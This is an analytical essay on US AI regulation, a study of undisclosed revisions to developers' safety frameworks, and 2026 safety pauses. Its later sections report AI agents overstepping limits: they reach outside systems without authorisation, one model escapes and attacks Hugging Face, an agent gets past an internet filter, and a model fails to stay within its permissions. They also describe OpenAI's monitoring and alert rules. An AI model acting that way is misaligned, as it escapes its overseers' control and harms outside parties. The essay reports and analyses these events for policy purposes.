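Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, arguing that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

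Members of both parties have offered federal safety rules in exchange for pre-empting state laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would have required large developers to write and implement safety plans and, for three years, would have pre-empted state laws on developing AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that, as written, its pre-emption made it harmful overall.

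In July the same two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

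Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October. The bill would let federal officials block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models* reports that the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge, and that no other federal agency could halt a model independently. Registered evaluators would assess developers and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators if the fee did not depend on the findings.

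Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticised the figures as too high. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define which risks a framework must cover, including risks that are foreseeable but not imminent, while Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may intervene. SB 53, however, gives officials no power to block a model at any level of danger.

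The draft would also override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, including much of SB 53 and probably the Illinois audit rules. The federal law would still require developers to have safety frameworks, but developers might no longer have to justify changes to those frameworks unless Congress included an equivalent of California's 30-day rule.

In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should not pre-empt state law without a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own policy proposal. After the leak, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated the company's ideas into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the pre-emption text to clarify that states kept an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a developer's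 capacity to shut down a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi considered the promised revision an improvement but still unacceptable, because the draft did not offer a very strong federal standard in return.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more sympathetic. In remarks reprinted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the bill "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing one. He judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to make detailed rules, but noted that a president hostile to one AI company could abuse both powers. This is a real concern for Anthropic, which the federal government forced to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to The Straits Times'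 *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Even so, distrust of federal officials is a better reason for requiring a judge's approval than for overriding state disclosure rules.

By December, broad pre-emption had become less likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, though she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

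The industry still wants a single standard. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, warned at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state rules could be especially costly for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed the three-year pre-emption provision because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If Congress adopts Trahan's approach, a state could go further than SB 53 and require developers to give public notice before weakening a framework.

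## 2025 to 2026: studies that count what changed and what was disclosed

California doesn't require developers to list every change to their safety frameworks, so anyone who relies on a company's explanation may miss some. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to measure how many changes such a reader would miss.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each company had published about its revisions. Only seven of the twelve had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu traced commitments through twelve of their revisions and recorded 710 entries. Each entry is one commitment in one revision, so the same commitment can appear several times.

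### What makes a change silent

Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu then checked the next version of the document to see whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment, or had moved it to another document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu also recorded new commitments.

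A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, the threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what happens as a result. Rewording with the same force did not count.

Zhu then classed a change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the account covered the commitment or its general topic without giving the direction or substance. For example, Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. It described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which doesn't tell the reader that the discussions became less frequent. A change was silent if the account didn't mention even the general topic.

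The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not. When OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework with version 2, it made 42 material changes. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and said nothing about 10.

$$\text{strict}=\frac{14+10}{42}=\frac{24}{42}\approx 57\%\qquad\qquad \text{lenient}=\frac{10}{42}\approx 24\%$$

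OpenAI announced its competitor clause but not its footnote on derived models. Another unannounced change reduced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to a discretionary clause about outside evaluators.

### Eight explained revisions and four unexplained ones

Developers published some account of eight of the twelve revisions.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
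|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
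| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Google DeepMind's update to version 3.1 is the only one where readers could use the company's own account to clearly identify more than half of the changes.

The totals leave out xAI, which made 88 material changes over four revisions and explained none of them. Zhu gives xAI no rate because there was no account of the changes to compare with the text. This definition is defensible, but it makes the industry's disclosure look better by omitting the company that disclosed least. If all 88 changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent.

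Developers also sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. In March 2025, Meta deleted a few words from its framework's scope statement but kept the label "version 1.1". The earlier text applied to models that match or exceed the current frontier, and the replacement no longer mentioned models that only match it.

The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaching its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, runs a monitor, the AI Policy Watchtower, that logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Such a log can alert people to a particular change, but, as Zhu points out, it doesn't measure what share of changes the companies disclosed or test whether some kinds of change are harder to spot than others.

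### A long explanation and an incomplete list

Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its RSP in more than 14,000 words, by far the longest account in the study. Even so, 58 of the 86 material changes counted as silent under the study's strict reading, and 27 under its lenient one.

Anthropic openly withdrew its commitment to pause, and Zhu counts that change as announced. But it didn't mention that it had stopped promising to maintain a list of capabilities that might need more than its baseline safeguards. It also moved its security audit commitments into its Frontier Compliance Framework without telling readers of the announcement where they had gone. It announced that it would publish Risk Reports every three to six months, but not that it was dropping the rule to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

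Stelling, Murray and colleagues updated *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) to cover version 3.0. They treated the same revision as evidence that developers can be more transparent, because Anthropic gave extensive public reasons for it. Both assessments are right, since Anthropic explained why it had changed its approach, but readers still had to compare the two documents line by line to find everything it had changed.

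A redline would have solved most of this problem, because it marks every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions, and Zhu gives those revisions a silent rate of zero for that reason. To check this assumption, Zhu traced the update from version 3.0 to 3.1 in full and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but on the strict reading two of them were silent in the changelog and the entry on Anthropic's policy page. Readers of the redline still had to work out for themselves whether those two changes made the policy stricter or looser.

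Zhu wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction. A developer can satisfy California's duty to give a justification, or the European duty to keep a changelog, with a general description. The study gives some support for requiring a list, since silent rates tended to be lower when companies listed more separate items, while the length of the explanation mattered less. Eight revisions are too few to establish either pattern. A company could also comply in form only by listing hundreds of trivial edits and leaving readers to find the important ones. But a list would add little work, because the company has to write every change anyway.

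### "2x" and "would"

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed an example figure from its first threshold for automating AI research. Under version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model met the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Under version 3.0, the model must have "been used" to accelerate progress substantially "from historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

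Without the "2x", it is unclear how much acceleration is substantial. "Historical" is also a looser baseline than 2020 to 2024. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI progress ran at a rate of 1 in those years and 1.5 in 2025, and that a new model raises it to 2. That is double the 2020 to 2024 rate, so it matches the old example, but it is only a third more than the 2025 rate, which the company could argue is not substantial. Removing "can" may matter more than either of these changes. A test showing that the model could speed up research that much might have been enough under the old wording, but the new wording requires that somebody has already used it to do so.

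In the same revision, Google DeepMind replaced a promise that its safety case "will be updated" with a statement that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of the three internal councils that oversaw the process with a reference to an "appropriate governance function".

xAI made a similar change between February and August 2025, as Stelling and colleagues describe. Where it had written "would", it now wrote "may" throughout. It had said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and now said "we may notify". It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and wrote instead that it may give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. In fairness to xAI, the February document was a draft, and a company can reasonably become more cautious when it finalises a policy. But a company that says it may do something has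 kept its word if it never does it, so nobody can use the August wording to show a breach.

xAI also had a numerical limit on dishonesty. It accepted a system for deployment only if the system was dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a benchmark called MASK. In June 2026 it replaced this limit with general criteria for acceptable risk.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and the researchers found that both weakened some commitments without clear justification. They add that a company might simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practice, or do the opposite. Some of the original promises may also have been badly drafted,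 so outsiders cannot easily tell whether an unexplained change is a sensible correction or a retreat.

### Which changes developers leave out

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found that 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated them. That share excludes 173 new commitments, so it does not mean that three-quarters of everything the companies wrote was a retreat. Counting every new commitment as a strengthening would lower the share to 48 per cent, but that probably goes too far, because some additions only say what a company may do. Zhu also counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, and excluding them lowers the original share from 75 to 70 per cent.

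Three revisions weakened fewer than half of the existing commitments they changed. Google DeepMind weakened 6 of 16 in version 3.1. Meta weakened 11 of 24 in its 2026 revision, which also added 57 commitments. xAI weakened 1 of 4 in a small revision in December 2025.

Developers disclosed weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings (28 of 54). Google DeepMind's version 3.1 is an extreme case. It was the best-disclosed revision in the study, but the company clearly announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings. In Anthropic's first revision, by contrast, strengthenings were more often silent than weakenings (60 per cent against 45 per cent).

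Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in her book on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Specialisation prevents anyone in an organisation from seeing everything it is doing. The people who write a changelog know which changes they meant to make but overlook many smaller ones. This would leave gaps in the changelog, but there is no obvious reason for the gaps to favour the company.

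The other explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this in 1977, and Nils Brunsson later called similar behaviour organised hypocrisy. Such an organisation would tend to advertise its new safeguards and say less about the ones it had loosened. Zhu thinks the many vague descriptions fit structural secrecy, and the difference between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling.

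The evidence for decoupling is weaker than the strict figures suggest, because on the lenient reading 33 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 30 per cent of strengthenings. Developers mentioned the subject of a weakening about as often as the subject of a strengthening, but they were less likely to say which way the commitment had moved, using words such as "sharpened" and "adjusting". An embarrassed company might choose such words, but so might an employee who is proud of the new sections and thinks of the other edits as tidying up. Only drafts, emails or testimony could show which explanation is right, so Zhu makes no claim about intent.

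### How far to trust the numbers

Claude models did much of the coding. Claude Fable 5.1 coded all 710 entries and then repeated the process three times, and Zhu reviewed several hundred entries individually. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Zhu was the only human coder, and had also written the coding rules and held the hypothesis.

Anthropic's models were therefore helping to assess Anthropic and its competitors. The results show no obvious favouritism, since the strict rate for Anthropic's two revisions together is 62 per cent, close to the overall rate of 64 per cent. But several models from one company may interpret text in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that their assessments are correct.

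Zhu measured how closely the two models that coded the sample matched Zhu's own codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The models scored at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and what kind of change it was, but about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced it. The second score is below the 0.667 that researchers customarily require even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements behind it were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

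The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, mainly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The finding that developers failed to identify most changes clearly is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many they did not announce at all.

Even the strict rate depends on what counts as one change. If a company says only that it has revised its security rules, a coder who divides those rules into three commitments will count three poorly disclosed changes where another coder counts one. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

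The coder also has to decide which new passage matches an old one. Zhu matched the RSP's original promise to pause with a passage in version 2.0 about reducing risk in the interim, and classified the change as a silent weakening. But Anthropic still said in version 2.2 that it would pause training if a model under development needed security that was not yet in place. A coder who matched the promise with that passage might have found a smaller change.

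The study also covers few revisions, and some of its comparisons rest on very few cases. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight explained revisions, but OpenAI's revision included only two strengthenings, and three others included four each. The strict rate was 60 per cent in the three revisions completed before California's law took effect and 67 per cent in the five completed afterwards. These rates give no sign that the law improved disclosure, but eight revisions are far too few to conclude that it failed. Zhu did not compare AI developers with other companies, such as banks or drug companies, so 64 per cent may be unusually bad or ordinary for a corporate policy.

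### The July 2026 review

In July 2026 the NPR and WBUR radio programme *Here & Now* covered the Future of Life Institute's review of AI companies' safety promises (WBUR, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology.

Seven academics and policy specialists graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally if danger approached. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

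Anthropic withdrew its general commitment to pause. OpenAI added a competitor clause but still promises to halt development at its Critical level if it has not specified adequate safeguards. Meta used to say it would not release a model that reached its High threshold, but now says it will release one if safeguards reduce the risk enough.

WBUR reported that the companies had "quietly" backed away from some safety protocols. "Quietly" does not fairly describe the best-known changes, because Anthropic explained its withdrawal at length, and OpenAI and Meta listed theirs in changelogs. It better describes some of the smaller changes in Zhu's study.

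The index records expert judgements, and its grades do not measure how much any promise changed. Each reviewer decided how to weigh the evidence, and not every reviewer graded every subject. The panel gave Anthropic the best grade for a safety framework, a B−, but also criticised it for abandoning the framework's central promise. Some of the index's 37 indicators concern political positions, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, whose general counsel has publicly disputed both Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their legal commitments.

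The three studies also overlap. The Future of Life Institute used indicators and evidence on safety frameworks from SaferAI, the organisation behind the study by Stelling and colleagues. Zhu calibrated the coding partly with examples from that study. All three report that Google DeepMind loosened its framework, but they rely partly on the same passages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

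### Changed clauses and changed risk

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the index as a sign that the voluntary safety system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. There is good evidence that written promises became weaker, but it shows much less about whether the models became more dangerous.

Zhu's method gives every commitment equal weight. Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly reviews counts as one weakening, and so does Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause training when a model needs better security. A company that loosened ten rules about paperwork and tightened its protection of model weights would count as having weakened ten commitments and strengthened one.

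A count of weakened commitments can also be high when current safeguards stay the same. Zhu found that Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments in version 3.0, while Williams and Freund found that the same revision lowered no existing safeguard. The security-audit commitment that Anthropic moved is hard to classify because its new wording is less specific, but it is now in a document that carries legal duties.

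A fully disclosed revision can still matter a great deal. Anthropic published a redline when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, so that revision has a silent rate of zero. To find out whether the change made theft of the model weights more likely, an outsider would need to know which employees had access to them, what controls those employees faced and whether the controls worked.

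## July to December 2026: incidents, staff pressure and pauses

By the middle of 2026 the largest developers had weakened their promises to pause. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had reached outside systems without authorisation during testing. Over the next five months both companies stopped or delayed some work, often when no written rule clearly required it.

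### OpenAI's August pauses

OpenAI's first pause was close to what its policy required. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards for Critical models during development as well as at release. OpenAI paused all work involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not classify the model as Critical until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, so it acted more than three weeks before the requirement was formally triggered.

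OpenAI announced wider pauses on 18 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. At the time of the announcement, it was still holding back its largest planned run while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. It also stopped its most capable models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It later restored access with tighter restrictions and assessed each project before letting it resume. In mid-August many Astra projects were still waiting for secure environments.

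The framework's rule for Critical models explains only part of this. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, and it played no part in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the attack and the company's early findings about Astra as reasons for concern. The wider pauses look like a decision by OpenAI's leaders, although the framework made part of that decision easier to defend.

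Those leaders also decided when work could restart. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that people could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. The pause would last until the requirements were met, with no set end date, but OpenAI wrote those requirements and judged whether each project met them.

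OpenAI's new monitoring system includes a stricter rule on a smaller scale. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and send suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule for releasing a model is less strict, because the chief executive or a designee can accept the remaining risk.

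OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a fifth of the machine, which slightly overstates it. A task that once needed 100 chips now needs 120, so monitoring uses a sixth of them, and a company with a fixed number of chips can do only 83 per cent as much of the monitored work as before. Security also took engineers' time. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says the company paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

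### A framework still in draft

OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together and to take more account of the environments in which its models operate.

The July attack had shown that safety rules tied to a capability threshold offer no protection if the developer wrongly believes that a model is below it. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

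On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers "should" have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Such a rule would be stricter than the April 2025 framework because it would apply to every frontier run, whatever the company's tests had found.

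OpenAI called the safety case an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* again described the company's safeguards, from isolated test environments to the disclosure of incidents. No replacement for the April 2025 framework was publicly known by early December, so the competitor clause appears to remain in force. OpenAI has not clearly indicated whether it will keep the clause.

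OpenAI may be about to use its revision power to tighten its policy. It had good reason to change its practices before finishing the revised policy, since its models were already dangerous enough to attack another company. But until it publishes the revised policy, outsiders cannot compare the new commitments with the old ones, and OpenAI can change its practices again without revising anything.

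### The September pause and a cancelled release

OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

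Astra was by then officially Critical, so the framework may have required the pause, but OpenAI did not describe the pause as an obligation. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, listed it among the "consequential safety decisions" the company had made without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. OpenAI said the pause came at "a real competitive cost", but did not give an amount or an end date.

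In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. This was a sacrifice, because OpenAI chose not to sell a model that was close to release. But the gap in its product line was short, as OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to a headline accompanying Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI had corrected the fault in the new version, or how much of that version's training took place before the pause.

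### Staff pressure and a disputed reorganisation

Employees had been asking for restraint too. More than 1,300 people at AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier", according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures blog, which is weak evidence for the exact number. The commenter linked the letter to the prospect of AI systems soon developing their own successors. In August, thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the Hugging Face attack had left many people far more alarmed about the models' capabilities and the companies' supervision of them.

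Staff at a single developer can make it harder for their leaders to go ahead, but those leaders may still worry that a rival will not wait. A letter signed by staff at several companies can ease that worry a little if the rival's staff are making the same demand.

Senior figures soon made similar arguments. On 6 September Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*. According to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026), it argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Six days later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Sam Altman said he agreed. This endorsed the letter's general aim, but a general agreement to slow down commits a company to very little until someone specifies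 the amount.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Giving up the equity made his protest more credible, but no public evidence shows that the protest changed a decision at Anthropic. The motives behind such resignations are easy to overstate. For example, City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* says that changes to safety policy reportedly contributed to Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February, but gives no source.

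OpenAI may have weakened one of its internal checks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper, OpenAI gave responsibility for biological risk, cybersecurity and other subjects to senior staff in existing teams as part of streamlining before a stock market listing.

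OpenAI denied this and said that the team still existed and that the leaders for each subject reported to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. Constantin added the denial the next day and admitted she should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both sides agree that different people are responsible for different risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. The original article concluded that no single team now had an overview of all the risks, but the head of safety might have one if the subject leaders report to her properly. The reorganisation resembles what happened to the Superalignment team in 2024. But this time OpenAI spent heavily on monitoring and security in the following weeks, so the change did not mean it was losing interest in safety work.

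### Anthropic reaches a threshold

Anthropic first cut back on risky work over the summer. It wrote on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests run by outside organisations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

In November Anthropic passed one of the thresholds in its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). On the eve of the company's listing, the Financial Times reported that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll. Techkoll also cites CASRAI, a research administration organisation, for a change in Anthropic's investor filing. Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development, and by 10 November had changed this to "has met". The details deserve some caution because both reports are second-hand and Techkoll's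 article is AI-written, with review by an editor.

METR's independent researchers reached a similar conclusion after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff at the company's invitation. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is close to Anthropic's threshold, which the company had defined as compressing two years of progress into one. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic measures against progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR measured against the previous year, and the company's staff and computing power may also have grown.

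Under the policy that Anthropic replaced in February, crossing this threshold without ASL-4 security could have forced a pause. The current policy triggers an outside review if Anthropic significantly redacts a Risk Report on such a model, but it requires a delay only in two competitive situations, one of which is Anthropic having a significant lead. Amodei has since written that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which would make it easy to conclude that Anthropic has no such lead. Nothing public suggests that either requirement to delay applied in November.

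The February rewrite had therefore begun to matter in practice. Critics had proposed judging it by whether Anthropic met its own recommendations for the industry while it was ahead. thezvi cited forecaster Peter Wildeford's argument that if Anthropic did not, voluntary self-governance would have largely failed. At this threshold, those recommendations probably include SL4 security. Anthropic has not publicly claimed to have reached SL4, and its next decision suggests that it had not.

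### Six weeks, and then fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, would start in January instead of November. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company planned in the meantime to protect its model weights better, improve the model's alignment and move more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei thought that AI tools were uncovering similar numbers across the industry.

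He said that no incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the delay, and he did not present it as a requirement of the RSP. Anthropic will extend the delay if its leaders are dissatisfied with progress by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, makes several fair objections. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The company had already disclosed the delay in its investor filing of 26 October, which said it had "recently" chosen to postpone pre-training by more than a month. It also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

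The October filing also helps Anthropic's case. False statements to investors carry legal risk, so the blogger accepts that the company probably did postpone something. The timing helps too, because Anthropic made the decision before the worst publicity of November, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement by prominent people condemning Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself. The company also seems to have decided before it told investors that it had crossed the threshold. However, Coxon's resignation and the staff letter came before the decision, so pressure may still have played a part.

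A six-week delay is substantial if Amodei is right about how close the companies are. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over the nearest American rival. He put the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months, so the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Some of the buying was unrelated to the essay, because funds that track an MSCI index had to buy the shares before the close. Still, the rise does not support the common fear that shareholders will immediately punish a listed company for slowing down.

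Anthropic is also holding back finished models. Eadicicco (2026) reports that it has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. According to Tech Trenches, the pause affects some of the newer models and lasts until Anthropic has improved the classifiers that block misuse. This is closer to an ordinary safety requirement than the training delay is, because a particular safeguard has to be ready first, although Anthropic again decides when it is ready.

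Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It may use the model for safety, security and alignment work as soon as the model is cleared for internal use. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

If researchers worked 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the old one (a made-up figure), using the old one for 14 days would set them back just under five days, because they would do only what takes 9.3 days with the new one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back 20 to 30 days. The voluntary rule is therefore a very small restraint, though it would matter more if each model sped up research by a larger factor. Anthropic also decides which projects count as safety work, and some, such as research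 on making a model follow instructions more reliably, could reasonably count as both safety and capability work.

### Outside evaluators and a White House accord

Independent specialists working inside the companies could check some of these claims. In September Anthropic promised to admit these "embedded evaluators" and give them "employee-like access", without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI then made the same promise. Evaluators with that access could see when a training run was due to start, whether staff used a new model during the 14-day wait, and which work the company classified as safety research.

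The companies have given outside evaluators only part of the access they promised, as thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, while welcoming what they have given. Even a company with no misconduct to hide has trade secrets, and giving outsiders an employee's view of them is expensive and inconvenient. Access allowed METR to study Anthropic's pace and give the public an estimate that did not come from the company alone. But the evaluators' role is to observe and report, and nothing in the announced promise allows them to stop a training run.

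Amodei now wants the law to go further. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and powers for regulators to block training or internal use as well as release. He also wrote that federal law should be a minimum and states should be free to exceed it in most areas. This is a marked change from the draft bill that leaked in October, which would have overridden much of California's law. The new position came about six weeks after severe public criticism, so publicity does seem able to change a company's position. However, Anthropic had already promised, as soon as the draft leaked, to revise it.

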